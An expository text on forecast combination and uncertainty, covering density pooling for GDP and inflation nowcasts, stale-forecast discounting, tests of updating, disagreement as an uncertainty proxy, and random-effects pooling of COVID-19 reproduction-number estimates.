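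In a simulation, the extra term that allows for error helped when data were missing, as they would be in the middle of a quarter. The new method scored 0.46 and the best single model 3.88, where lower is better. The term did some harm when the data were complete and the true model was among the four, with the new method scoring −0.07 and the best single model −0.22.

### Results from Canada and for inflation

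In the Bank of Canada study *Nowcasting Canadian GDP with Density Combinations*, Chernis and Webley (2022) combined 98 models at 12 dates in each six-month forecasting cycle, with outcomes from 2000 to 2019. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict several series from their joint past, benefited most from Canada's monthly GDP figure. Stacking gave this class of models 27% of the weight at the first date in the cycle and 76% at the last.

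Stacking all 98 models at once was the only one of eight weighting methods whose distributions passed a calibration test on most dates. Its scores were never the best, but the gap between it and the best-scoring method became negligible about halfway through the cycle.

Those results rest on revised data. For 2013 to 2019 the Bank also had the figures as they stood at the time. With these, the scores were up to about 10% worse at the first eight dates and 35 to 60% worse at the shortest horizons, when the monthly GDP figures came in. Early monthly figures are less informative than revised ones. The weights also changed, with 23 models above the average weight at the last date, compared with 8 when the same period was run on revised data. Several models that use share prices, drilling rig counts or other data that are never revised gained weight. Weights learned from today's version of the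 data will therefore be too high for models that depend on heavily revised series.

Inflation nowcasts can change every trading day because petrol and oil prices do. In *Real-Time Density Nowcasts of US Inflation*, Knotek and Zaman (2020) combined 132 model variants from three classes at the Cleveland Fed and tested them on data from 2000 to 2015. They chose between the linear and the logarithmic pool based on past performance, which favoured the linear pool every time. For overall inflation, weighting by the logarithmic score soon gave almost all the weight to one class, which switches between equations depending on which components have already been published. For core inflation, which excludes food and energy, the leading class changed over time.

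Weights chosen to give the best calibration achieved it, but they favoured models with realistic widths and poor central estimates, and the scores for overall inflation were worse. The best class alone sometimes scored significantly better than the full combination of classes, although its calibration was worse.

Knotek and Zaman also compared their combined nowcasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using only data available on the survey dates. The nowcasts were significantly more accurate than the survey for overall inflation and about as accurate for core inflation. A later Cleveland Fed paper, *Nowcasting Inflation* (2024), found the same pattern for 1999 to 2022 with a single small model, so the gains may come more from timely energy price data than from combining forecasts.

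### Forecasts of different ages

The forecasts in the Cleveland comparison needed matching dates because a newer forecast has an unfair advantage. Anyone combining published forecasts has the same problem. For example, the Atlanta Fed scheduled GDPNow updates for 1 and 5 May 2026, whereas the Survey of Professional Forecasters comes out once a quarter.

Take two forecasters, one with a fresh forecast and one whose forecast is $k$ weeks old. Each makes an individual error with variance $v$, and a typical week brings news with variance $s^2$. They also share some errors, which do not affect the gap between them. The expected squared gap is

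$$2v + ks^2$$

With $v$ = 0.16 and $s^2$ = 0.04, the squared gap is 0.32 for two fresh forecasts and 0.64 if one is eight weeks old, so half of the second figure is due to age. Other gaps, like the one between the New York and Atlanta nowcasts of October 2026, have little to do with age.

A forecaster's own superseded forecast should get no weight if the new one makes good use of the same data and more. An old forecast from somebody else can still help, because its individual error is different. The best weight on it is

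$$w_{\text{old}} = \frac{v}{2v + ks^2}$$

which falls from a half for a fresh forecast to a third after four weeks and a quarter after eight. The table compares this discount with three alternatives. It gives the standard deviation of the combined error, leaving out the shared part that no weights can remove.

| Age of the older forecast | Equal weights | Discard it | Discount by age | Adjust for news, then average equally |
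|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 8 weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 16 weeks | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In this example, discarding the old forecast is better than equal weighting only after eight weeks. In general, it is better once the accumulated news variance $ks^2$ exceeds $2v$. An old forecast is therefore worth keeping longer when little news arrives, or when forecasters differ a lot for reasons other than age. If the old forecast is a distribution, discounting should also widen it by adding $ks^2$ to its variance.

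Adjustment does best in the table because the calculation assumes that the combiner knows exactly how the older forecaster would have reacted to the news. In practice the combiner has to borrow a model's reaction:

$$m_{\text{adj}} = m_{\text{old}} + \beta\,(g_{\text{now}} - g_{\text{then}})$$

where $g$ is the model's nowcast on each date. With $\beta = 1$, this adds the whole of the model's news since the old forecast. That can go badly wrong. GDPNow fell from 5.1% on 17 September 2026 to 3.3% on 28 October. An economist who forecast 3% on 17 September would have ended up at 1.2% after the adjustment, although BEA's first figure was 3.4%. The September data had made GDPNow unusually optimistic, so later data disappointed it by more than they would have disappointed the economist.

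A smaller $\beta$ is safer. The combiner can estimate $\beta$ from past cases in which similar forecasters issued a second forecast, by measuring how far they moved for each point the model moved. An adjusted forecast also needs less discounting for age. If the adjustment removes half of the news variance, an eight-week-old forecast becomes as useful as an unadjusted four-week-old one.

### Testing for over-reaction and under-reaction

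If a forecast makes full use of the available information, nobody with the same information can predict its next change. William Nordhaus turned this into a test for economic forecasts in 1987. Let $r_t = m_t - m_{t-1}$ be the change in successive forecasts of the same quantity, and estimate

$$r_t = a + b\,r_{t-1} + u_t$$

Both $a$ and $b$ should be zero. A positive $b$ means changes tend to continue in the same direction, so the forecaster under-reacts. A negative $b$ means changes tend to reverse, which suggests over-reaction or random noise in the estimates.

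For example, a cautious forecaster might move only halfway towards what the evidence supports each week. The slope $b$ is then 0.5, and users can correct for this by adding $b/(1-b)$ times the latest change to the forecast. If the forecast rises from 2.0% to 2.4%, the corrected value is 2.8%.

Chernis and Webley's nowcasts for the second quarter of 2020 look like under-reaction. The mean nowcast fell from −9.7% on 29 April to −18.5% on 8 May, −28% on 14 May and −32% on 29 May, while GDP actually fell at an annual rate of 38.7% that quarter. Anyone who had read about the lockdowns could have predicted the direction of these changes. But the models had no data on lockdowns, so they may still have made good use of the data they did have. One such episode can't show whether they under-react in general.

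A combined forecast can fail the test even if every component passes. Suppose half the forecasters update in odd weeks and half in even weeks. Half the effect of each piece of news reaches the average at once and the other half a week later, which again gives a slope of 0.5. A positive slope in the combined forecast is a sign that some components are out of date. Smoothing has a similar effect. If a publisher reports the average of the last four weekly estimates, successive changes in the published figure have a correlation of 0.75 even if the weekly estimates are perfect.

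For the probability of a yes-or-no event there is a second test. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at 50%. If the next change is unpredictable, the expected value of $p_{t+1}$ is $p_t$, and so

$$E\left[(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_{t+1}^2\right] - p_t^2 = p_t(1-p_t) - E\left[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\right]$$

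The expected squared change in a forecast $p$ equals the expected fall in its uncertainty, $p(1-p)$. Uncertainty is zero once the answer is known, so all the squared changes should add up, on average, to the starting value of $p(1-p)$. For a forecast that starts at 50%, they should total 0.25 on average, including the final change to 0% or 100%.

The squared changes in a single forecast can add up to more or less than this average. For example, the probability that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the squared changes total 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

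Too much movement indicates that a forecaster over-reacted to new evidence or neglected what they knew before, and too little indicates the opposite. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal once they had removed very rapid price changes. A baseball algorithm's forecasts moved slightly too little.

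The two tests detect different faults. Too much movement means that probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%, regardless of their last change. The regression is better at detecting jumps that reverse in the next period.

For numerical forecasts, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in the forecast's variance, so the test requires forecasts that state their widths. In the industrial production example, the variance falls from 2.25 to 1.69, so the typical change should be about 0.75 points. If nowcasts with those widths typically moved by 1.5 points at such releases, either the stated widths or their reactions to the data would be wrong.

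### Estimates published every week

Publishing weekly divides the same total justified movement into smaller steps. A question that starts at 50% and resolves after a year has 52 weekly changes, with an average squared change of 0.25/52. That corresponds to about 7 percentage points a week, or less in the earlier weeks if most of the information arrives at the end.

Questions that stay open justify far less movement. If a group of forecasts starts at 50% and stands at 40% or 60% a year later, uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01, which allows typical changes of 1.4 points a week. Weekly swings of 5 points, squared and added up over the year, would total 0.13, or 13 times the fall in uncertainty.

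Estimation noise, like over-reaction, makes a forecast move too much. If each weekly estimate contains an independent error of 3 points, the errors alone add about 0.09 to the movement over a year, more than a third of what is justified for a question that resolves. A publisher can reduce this by leaving the estimate unchanged in weeks without relevant information. The width should not shrink in those weeks either.

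One series is rarely enough to judge whether a forecaster updates correctly. Augenblick and Rabin show that if the forecaster does, a forecast that starts at 50% has at most a 5% probability of total movement above 2.69. A series that moves by 5 points a week would take about 20 years to reach that total. They recommend their test of averages only if the total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes about a dozen resolved questions that began at 50%. The regression takes less time, since a year of weekly changes is enough to detect a slope of about 0.3, though not one of 0.1.

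A forecaster can run the regression before the final value is known. But it can't detect an error that stays the same from week to week, such as the one BEA's later revision added to every GDP nowcast.

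## What disagreement measures and what it misses

Economists often use disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty, because most surveys ask forecasters only for a single number. How well the proxy works depends on how much of their error the forecasters share.

### Common and individual errors

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, split each forecaster's error into two parts. If $y$ is the final value and $m_i$ the forecast of forecaster $i$,

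$$y - m_i = c + u_i$$

The common shock $c$ affects every forecast equally, and for a nowcast it includes the later revision to the data. The individual error $u_i$ comes from the forecaster's own model, information and judgement. In the simplest version, the errors have mean zero and are independent of each other, with variance $\sigma_c^2$ for $c$ and $\sigma_u^2$ for each $u_i$.

Subtracting the average forecast $\bar{m}$ removes the common shock:

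$$m_i - \bar{m} = -(u_i - \bar{u})$$

For $N$ forecasters, the expected disagreement is therefore $\sigma_u^2(1 - 1/N)$, which is close to $\sigma_u^2$ in a large group. The variance of a single forecaster's error is $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2$, so

$$\text{uncertainty} = \text{disagreement} + \text{variance of the common shock}$$

Suppose the common shock has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the forecasts differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of a typical forecaster's error is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and disagreement accounts for only 20% of it. The error's standard deviation is 1.12 points, more than twice the disagreement. A 90% interval with its width based on the disagreement would contain the final value only 54% of the time.

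Changes in disagreement can also be a poor measure of changes in uncertainty. If disagreement in the example doubled from 0.5 to 1 point, uncertainty would rise by 26%. If the standard deviation of the common shock doubled instead, uncertainty would rise by 84%, but disagreement would stay at 0.5 points.

### Long horizons and unstable periods

The common shock is the sum of everything unforeseen that happens between the forecast and the end of the target period. Suppose each quarter brings a new shock with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and disagreement stays at 0.5. Disagreement then makes up half of the variance one quarter ahead, 20% at four quarters, as in the example above, and only 8% at twelve. In practice disagreement may also grow with the horizon, but forecasters have no evidence about most later shocks, so they have little reason to differ over them.

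The proxy works best when the variance of the common shock hardly changes, because uncertainty then rises and falls with disagreement. It is least reliable in unstable periods, when users most need to know how uncertain a forecast is, because that variance can rise sharply without any change in disagreement. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, Lahiri and Sheng found that uncertainty and disagreement moved together to a meaningful extent only when volatility was low, as Rich and Tracy recount in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (2017).

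### Why an average gains from disagreement

For an average of several forecasts, disagreement can be an advantage. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed this for groups of neural networks, but their proof works for any forecasts. Write each error as

$$y - m_i = (y - \bar{m}) - (m_i - \bar{m})$$

then square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term disappears because the deviations from the average sum to zero. Rearranging gives

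$$(y - \bar{m})^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y - m_i)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2$$

This is the identity behind the linear pool's excess width: the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the disagreement.

The three growth estimates of 28 October have an average squared error of 1.75 against the November figure, and their disagreement, measured as a variance, is 0.06. The difference, 1.69, is the squared error of their average, which missed by 1.3 points. Averaging helped very little because the estimates were so close together.

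Unlike Lahiri and Sheng's result, this identity needs no assumptions about the errors and holds in each individual case. It makes disagreement a lower limit for the average squared error, since the squared error of the average forecast can't be negative. If forecasts are far apart, at least some of them must be far from the truth, but forecasts that are close together may all be right or all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby note that networks with a strong shared bias agree with each other even on inputs outside their training data.

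Krogh and Vedelsby used the lower limit in an experiment. They trained five networks to learn a simple step-shaped function. At each stage, the researchers looked at 800 random inputs, found the one on which the networks disagreed most, and added it to the training data with its correct value. The networks learned faster than with randomly chosen examples. So disagreement can show where better data would help, even if it can't measure the total error.

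*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applied the identity to language models that forecast world events. The researchers tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament and looked for the best combination of five forecasts. On the scoring scale, a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was the third most accurate model on its own. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave very similar forecasts, and leaving out either one lowered the score by less than 0.1. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

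### The typical forecaster and the average

Disagreement adds to uncertainty in Lahiri and Sheng's result but lowers the error in Krogh and Vedelsby's. There is no contradiction, because Lahiri and Sheng describe the error of a typical forecaster, meaning one picked at random, while Krogh and Vedelsby describe the error of the group's average. In expectation, both results come down to

$$\underbrace{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2}_{\text{typical forecaster}} = \underbrace{\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{N}}_{\text{average}} + \underbrace{\sigma_u^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

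With ten forecasters in the earlier example, this is 1.25 = 1.025 + 0.225.

The effect of more disagreement on the average forecast depends on what stays the same. If the common shock is no larger than before, more disagreement means individual forecasters have become less accurate, and the average of a large group is about as good as it was. If individual forecasters are as accurate as before, more disagreement means they share less of their error, and the average improves.

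Anyone who publishes a combined forecast has to decide which of these errors its interval should describe. Lahiri and colleagues argue for the typical forecaster's error, because they think a policymaker with several expert forecasts faces the uncertainty of an expert drawn at random from the group. They would measure this uncertainty by the root mean square of all forecasters' past errors, which includes disagreement, as the linear pool's variance does. The root mean squared error of the average forecast leaves out most of the disagreement and, in a large group, approaches $\sigma_c$.

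The US central bank's policymakers use a benchmark that lies between the two. It is the average of the forecasters' individual root mean squared errors. If some forecasters are much less accurate than others, this average is lower than the typical forecaster's error as Lahiri and colleagues define it. The difference was tiny for professional forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1991 to 2017. For US households' inflation expectations from 1979 to 2017, the average was 2 to 14% lower, depending on the period.

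The argument for using the typical forecaster's error applies to a user who will rely on one expert without knowing which is best. For a user who relies on the average, it makes the interval too wide, because the final value scatters around the average with the average's own error. The effect can be small. With a common standard deviation of 1 and a disagreement of 0.5, a 90% interval of the typical forecaster's width, centred on a large group's average, would contain the final value about 93% of the time. With a disagreement of 1, it would do so 98% of the time.

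### Four combinations of disagreement and uncertainty

Zarnowitz and Lambros (1983) pointed out in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* that disagreement can be high or low whether uncertainty is high or low. The table gives a possible cause for each combination.

| Disagreement | Uncertainty | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Most of the data are in, and little revision is likely |
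| Low | High | Forecasters copy each other, or all lack the same data |
| High | Low | Forecasters use different definitions of the target |
| High | High | A new kind of event, such as a financial crisis, which forecasters interpret differently |

Herding, in which forecasters copy one another, can hide uncertainty without improving the combined forecast. Suppose three forecasters privately expect growth of 2%, 3% and 4%, and each moves halfway towards the average before publishing. The published forecasts are 2.5%, 3% and 3.5%. Disagreement has halved, but the average is still 3%, so its error is unchanged. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that herding may even increase when uncertainty is high, because forecasters who know little about a distant target may prefer a shared mistake to one that makes them stand out.

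A shared gap in the data makes forecasts agree even if no forecaster copies another. The three nowcasts made from the reporting triangle were fairly close together, but unusually slow reporting that day would have made them all too low. More forecasters using the same 40 reports would probably land in the same range, and their agreement would look like stronger evidence even though they had added no data.

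Different definitions can make forecasters who agree appear to disagree. When Zarnowitz and Lambros checked survey replies about the growth of US output in current prices, they had to discard 47 that gave growth adjusted for inflation instead. Suppose nine forecasters expect output to grow by 10% in current prices, and a tenth, who agrees with them completely, reports the adjusted figure of 3%. The standard deviation of the ten replies is 2.1 percentage points. Forecasts made at different times can cause similar gaps.

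### Evidence from surveys

Some surveys ask forecasters for probabilities as well as a single number. Researchers can then compare disagreement with stated uncertainty, which is the average width of the forecasters' own distributions.

Zarnowitz and Lambros did this for a quarterly US survey, using 3,378 distributions from 80 regular participants for 1969 to 1981. The forecasters predicted the annual growth of output in current prices and the annual rise in the general price level. The table gives average standard deviations in percentage points, and the correlation between the two measures across years.

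| Quarters to the end of the target year | Output: disagreement | Output: stated uncertainty | Output: correlation | Prices: disagreement | Prices: stated uncertainty | Prices: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.34 | 0.76 | −0.29 |
| 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 4.5 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

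Disagreement was lower than stated uncertainty in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the correlations are positive, but each uses only 10 to 13 years of data, and only four differ from zero at the 10% significance level.

The gap was largest at the shortest horizon, whereas Lahiri and Sheng's result suggests that disagreement should miss the most uncertainty at long horizons. This may be partly because the forecasters' stated uncertainty hardly changed with the horizon. At 4.5 quarters, disagreement about output was 1.11 points. By Krogh and Vedelsby's lower limit, the forecasters' typical error must have been at least that large, so their average stated uncertainty of 0.98 was probably too low. Rich and Tracy review later work on this survey's successor, which found forecasters overconfident at horizons of a year or more and underconfident at shorter ones.

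The table also shows how easily a survey can produce a false link between the two measures. Both tend to fall within a year because each survey is closer to the end of the target year than the last. For this reason alone, the four average levels for output have a correlation of 0.94. Comparisons should therefore use forecasts with the same horizon, as Rich, Tracy and a colleague advised in the comments on Liberty Street Economics' *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015).

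Boero, Smith and Wallis, in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Prediction*, studied the Bank of England's survey of outside forecasters, which had between 23 and 38 usable replies each quarter. For nine-quarter-ahead forecasts made between 1998 and 2005, the correlation between disagreement and stated uncertainty was 0.03 for inflation and −0.11 for GDP growth.

At shorter horizons, nearly all of the correlation between the two measures for inflation came from one episode, when both fell after the Bank gained control of interest rates in 1997. With data from 1996 onwards, and after an adjustment for the changing horizon, the correlations were 0.63 for forecasts of the current year and 0.86 for the next, which seemed to support the proxy. From the second quarter of 1999, they were 0.02 and −0.08.

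These years were unusually calm, with inflation between 1.9% and 3.2%, so there was little change in uncertainty for disagreement to reflect. In *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters’ Uncertainty*, Boero, Smith and Wallis added data from the financial crisis and found a strong positive correlation between disagreement and uncertainty, mostly due to the start of the crisis. They concluded that only large swings in disagreement are informative about uncertainty. This fits poorly with the finding that the link is strongest when volatility is low. The results may differ because a crisis brings both larger common shocks and more varied interpretations, at least at first.

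The European Central Bank's eurozone survey gives less support for using disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty, even with the crisis included. For inflation forecasts one year ahead from 1999 to 2013, Liberty Street Economics reported essentially no correlation between the two, and a negative correlation for the years up to mid-2007. Disagreement jumped during the crisis and then returned to its earlier range, but stated uncertainty was still nearly 50% above its pre-crisis level at the end of 2013.

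Averages over a whole survey might hide a link that exists for individual forecasters. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, therefore measured each forecaster's disagreement as the average distance between that person's forecast and everybody else's:

$$d_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \ne j} |m_i - m_j|$$

They compared this with the width of the same person's distribution for growth, inflation and unemployment from 1999 to 2017. The link was too weak to matter economically, both before and after the financial crisis. Stated uncertainty depended a lot on the forecaster, because some people habitually give wider distributions than others, while disagreement depended more on the date.

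Disagreement can be useful even if it is only weakly linked to stated uncertainty, because stated widths can be wrong too. In their 2017 study of the same survey, Rich and Tracy compared both measures with the forecasters' actual errors. Among people forecasting at the same time, those who were further from the others tended to make larger errors and revise their forecasts more. People who stated wider distributions did not make larger errors in their point forecasts. Disagreement was thus the better guide to which forecasters would be wrong, but most of the variation in accuracy was between quarters, since some quarters were hard for everyone.

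### Agreed and disagreed uncertainty

Some researchers use changes in disagreement to find out what kind of uncertainty has increased. Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues (2023), in *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty*, start from a model in which people try to estimate a shock $x$ to the economy. Each person $i$ sees only a noisy private signal, $x + v_i$. The best estimate shrinks the signal towards zero:

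$$\hat{x}_i = \gamma\,(x + v_i), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the shock and $\sigma_v^2$ that of the noise. Forecast errors grow if either variance rises. With larger shocks, people's views of the economy become more alike, which Gambetti and colleagues call agreed uncertainty. With noisier signals, their views diverge, which is disagreed uncertainty.

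To measure disagreement, they used five questions about business conditions from the University of Michigan's monthly survey of US households, for 1978 to 2020. If $b$ per cent of people give an optimistic answer and $w$ per cent a pessimistic one, the index is

$$T = 1 - \frac{|b - w|}{100}$$

The disagreement measure is 1 if there are as many optimists as pessimists and 0 if everyone is on the same side. An overall index built from the five questions had a correlation of −0.62 with a standard measure of macroeconomic uncertainty and −0.57 with one of financial uncertainty. Households agreed more when the economy was harder to predict, largely because disagreement fell in recessions.

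Gambetti and colleagues then classified a rise in uncertainty as "agreed" if disagreement fell at the same time and "disagreed" if disagreement rose, and estimated how the economy responded to each. Industrial production and employment had large and lasting falls after a rise in agreed uncertainty. Both rose briefly after a rise in disagreed uncertainty, then returned to their previous levels. This classification relies on the model's prediction of which way disagreement moves.

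That prediction depends on how one measures disagreement. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the shock is one of its own standard deviations above zero. If the shock's standard deviation is also 1, 84% of people receive a positive signal and the index is 0.32. Doubling the shock's standard deviation to 2 raises that share to 98% and lowers the index to 0.05. But it also raises $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.8, so people respond more strongly to their private signals, and the standard deviation of their numerical estimates rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The same increase in uncertainty therefore lowers measured disagreement when people report only whether business will get better or worse, but raises it when they give a number.

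## Turning disagreement into an interval

A forecaster can derive an interval from disagreement in two ways. Random-effects pooling, a method from medical statistics, needs only the current estimates and their standard errors. Weather forecasters instead use past cases to learn how large errors usually are at each level of disagreement.

### Random-effects pooling

Suppose three research groups estimate an epidemic's reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Their estimates are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, each with a standard error of 0.05.

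If the estimates were independent and differed only through sampling error, their average of 1.1 would have a standard error of 0.05/√3 = 0.03. But sampling error alone would put three such estimates this far apart only about once in ten million cases. The groups must also differ in their data or assumptions, and random-effects pooling adds a term for this:

$$\hat\theta_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\theta, \tau^2)$$

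Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the estimate from group $i$, $\theta_i$ the value that group's method would give without sampling error, and $\varepsilon_i$ the sampling error, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The average over all methods of this kind is $\theta$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between them. With $k$ = 3 groups, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The variance within each estimate is 0.05² = 0.0025.
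2. The variance of the three estimates around their mean is (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²)/(3 − 1) = 0.04.
3. Sampling error explains 0.0025 of this, so the variance between methods is $\tau^2$ = 0.0375, and $\tau$ is 0.19.
4. The pooled mean weights each estimate by $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$. The weights are equal here, so the mean is 1.1.
5. The standard error of the pooled mean is $\sqrt{(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)/k}$ = √(0.04/3) = 0.12.
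6. The prediction standard deviation for a new group is $\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$ = √(0.0375 + 0.0133) = 0.23. Adding the new group's own sampling error leaves it at 0.23.

The subtraction in step 3 works if all the standard errors are equal. Otherwise statisticians usually estimate $\tau^2$ by restricted maximum likelihood.

| Calculation | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Chance of a value below 1 |
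|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 0.03 | 1.05 to 1.15 | 0.03% |
| Confidence interval for the pooled mean | 0.12 | 0.91 to 1.29 | 19% |
| Prediction interval for a new group | 0.23 | 0.73 to 1.47 | 33% |

The 0.03 is the sampling error left in the average if all three groups measure the same thing without bias, an assumption the data contradict. The 0.12 is the uncertainty in the average of all such methods. It is also the uncertainty in R itself if the methods' errors are independent and average out to zero. The 0.23 describes how far from the average a fourth group's result would probably fall. It suits a user who thinks the true R is no more likely to be near the average than any one group's result is.

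The prediction interval has a clearer meaning in medicine, because a treatment's effect can really differ between hospitals. A region has only one R at a given time, so the variance between methods is error. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* points out that readers sometimes mistake the confidence interval for a measure of how much studies vary. With twelve groups and the same spread, the standard error of the mean would fall to 0.06, but the prediction standard deviation would still be 0.20.

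Neither figure accounts for an error that all the groups share. If they all used the same faulty case counts and this added a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the uncertainty of the pooled mean would be 0.23 instead of 0.12.

Three estimates are also too few to estimate $\tau$ precisely. The Hartung-Knapp method allows for this by using a t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Its coverage was closer to the stated level in simulations, according to *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis*. In the example it widens the confidence interval to 0.76 to 1.44. The usual prediction interval has only $k-2$ degrees of freedom, an adjustment that *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes as ad hoc. Here it runs from −0.3 to 2.5, although R can't be negative. The forecaster needs more estimates or some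 outside knowledge of how much such methods differ.

### How the United Kingdom combined estimates of R

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK government published a range for R based on models from several academic and government groups. *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)* (Maishman, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes the method and applies it to 12 models and 12 nations or regions.

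Each group submitted five quantiles. The team used the median as the estimate and calculated the standard error by dividing the larger of the distances from the median to the 5% and 95% quantiles by 1.645. For strongly skewed estimates, it fitted a gamma distribution instead. It then estimated $\tau^2$ by restricted maximum likelihood and gave every model the same weight.

The choice to weight the models equally mattered most. Standard weighting gives more weight to models with narrow intervals, but an interval may be narrow only because the model leaves out some sources of uncertainty. In one region, nine models had median estimates of R from 0.68 to 1.06. Standard weighting gave a pooled R of 0.77, with a 90% interval from 0.75 to 0.78, and the published quantiles imply that two models with very narrow intervals had more than 95% of the weight. Equal weighting gave 0.81, with an interval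 from 0.71 to 0.90.

Equal weights have the opposite weakness, because models with very wide intervals can account for most of the combined interval's width. In the same region, two such models contributed about three quarters of the variance of the equally weighted mean. The estimated $\tau$ was only 0.002, so disagreement between models added almost nothing to the interval.

The choice between normal and Hartung-Knapp intervals hardly mattered with this many models. In another region, the normal interval was 0.75 to 0.85 and the Hartung-Knapp interval was 0.74 to 0.86. Both are intervals for the pooled mean, and five of the eleven models had medians outside the normal interval. A prediction interval for another model's underlying value would run from about 0.73 to 0.87.

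*Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* notes that the method treated the models as independent expert opinions. Several of the models, however, used the same data. Maishman and colleagues checked the independence assumption by adding a random effect for data type, which changed no result by more than 0.01. This check can detect differences between data types, but not an error common to all of them.

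The type of data can matter a lot. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that in September 2021, models fitted to case counts gave a combined R of 0.98 to 1.15, whereas models fitted to hospital data gave 0.80 to 0.93. The case data suggests that the epidemic was growing, and the hospital data that it was shrinking. Schools had just reopened, and hospital data can miss spread among young people, who rarely need admission. But case counts depend on how many people get tested. A user would have learned more from seeing both ranges than from seeing their average.

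Manley and colleagues found that giving each type of data equal weight barely changed the combined range. Using only the government's own models usually changed it little too, provided there were more than five. These checks show that the range was stable, but not that it was right. Nobody ever observes R, so nobody could measure how often the intervals contained the true value. As precautions, the team rounded the published range outwards to one decimal place and discussed the models every week, leaving one out only if it had a clear error or behaved in a way that made no epidemiological sense.

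### Learning the width from past errors

Weather forecasters find out within days how wrong they were. They run a model many times, with slightly different starting conditions or random changes to the model, and call the standard deviation of the results the spread. A method that Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues introduced in 2005 then sets the variance of the forecast error to

$$\text{variance} = a + b \times \text{spread}^2$$

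To estimate $a$ and $b$, a forecaster can regress the squared error of the average forecast on the squared spread, using past cases. Many forecasters instead choose the values that give the best average score. *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014) constrains both coefficients to be nonnegative. With $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.5, increasing the squared spread from 0.5 to 4 nearly triples the spread but raises the standard deviation only from 1.12 to 1.73, making the interval 55% wider.

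The coefficient $a$ is the variance that remains even if all the forecasts agree. The coefficient $b$ measures how much the expected squared error rises with disagreement. Their theoretical values depend on how the forecasts relate to the truth. In Lahiri and Sheng's model, with a common shock of constant variance $\sigma_c^2$, the expected squared error of an average of $N$ forecasts is $\sigma_c^2$ plus $1/N$ times the expected squared spread, so $a = \sigma_c^2$ and $b = 1/N$.

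In a perfect weather ensemble, by contrast, the truth behaves like one more member. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) explain in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that the expected squared error is then $(N+1)/N$ times the squared spread, so $a = 0$ and $b = 1 + 1/N$.

Random-effects pooling sets $a$ to zero and assumes a value for $b$. In the example, the squared spread of the three estimates of R is 0.04. The confidence interval uses a third of this as its variance ($b = 1/3$), and the prediction interval for a new estimate uses four thirds ($b = 4/3$). A regression on past cases instead estimates both the floor $a$ and the multiple $b$. If common shocks tend to be larger when forecasters disagree, the estimated $b$ will reflect that as well.

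A small number of forecasts flattens the slope, because their spread is a noisy measure of the true one. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, show that for a perfect system the regression slope, after a small correction for ensemble size, is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\sigma^2)}{\text{Var}(\sigma^2) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

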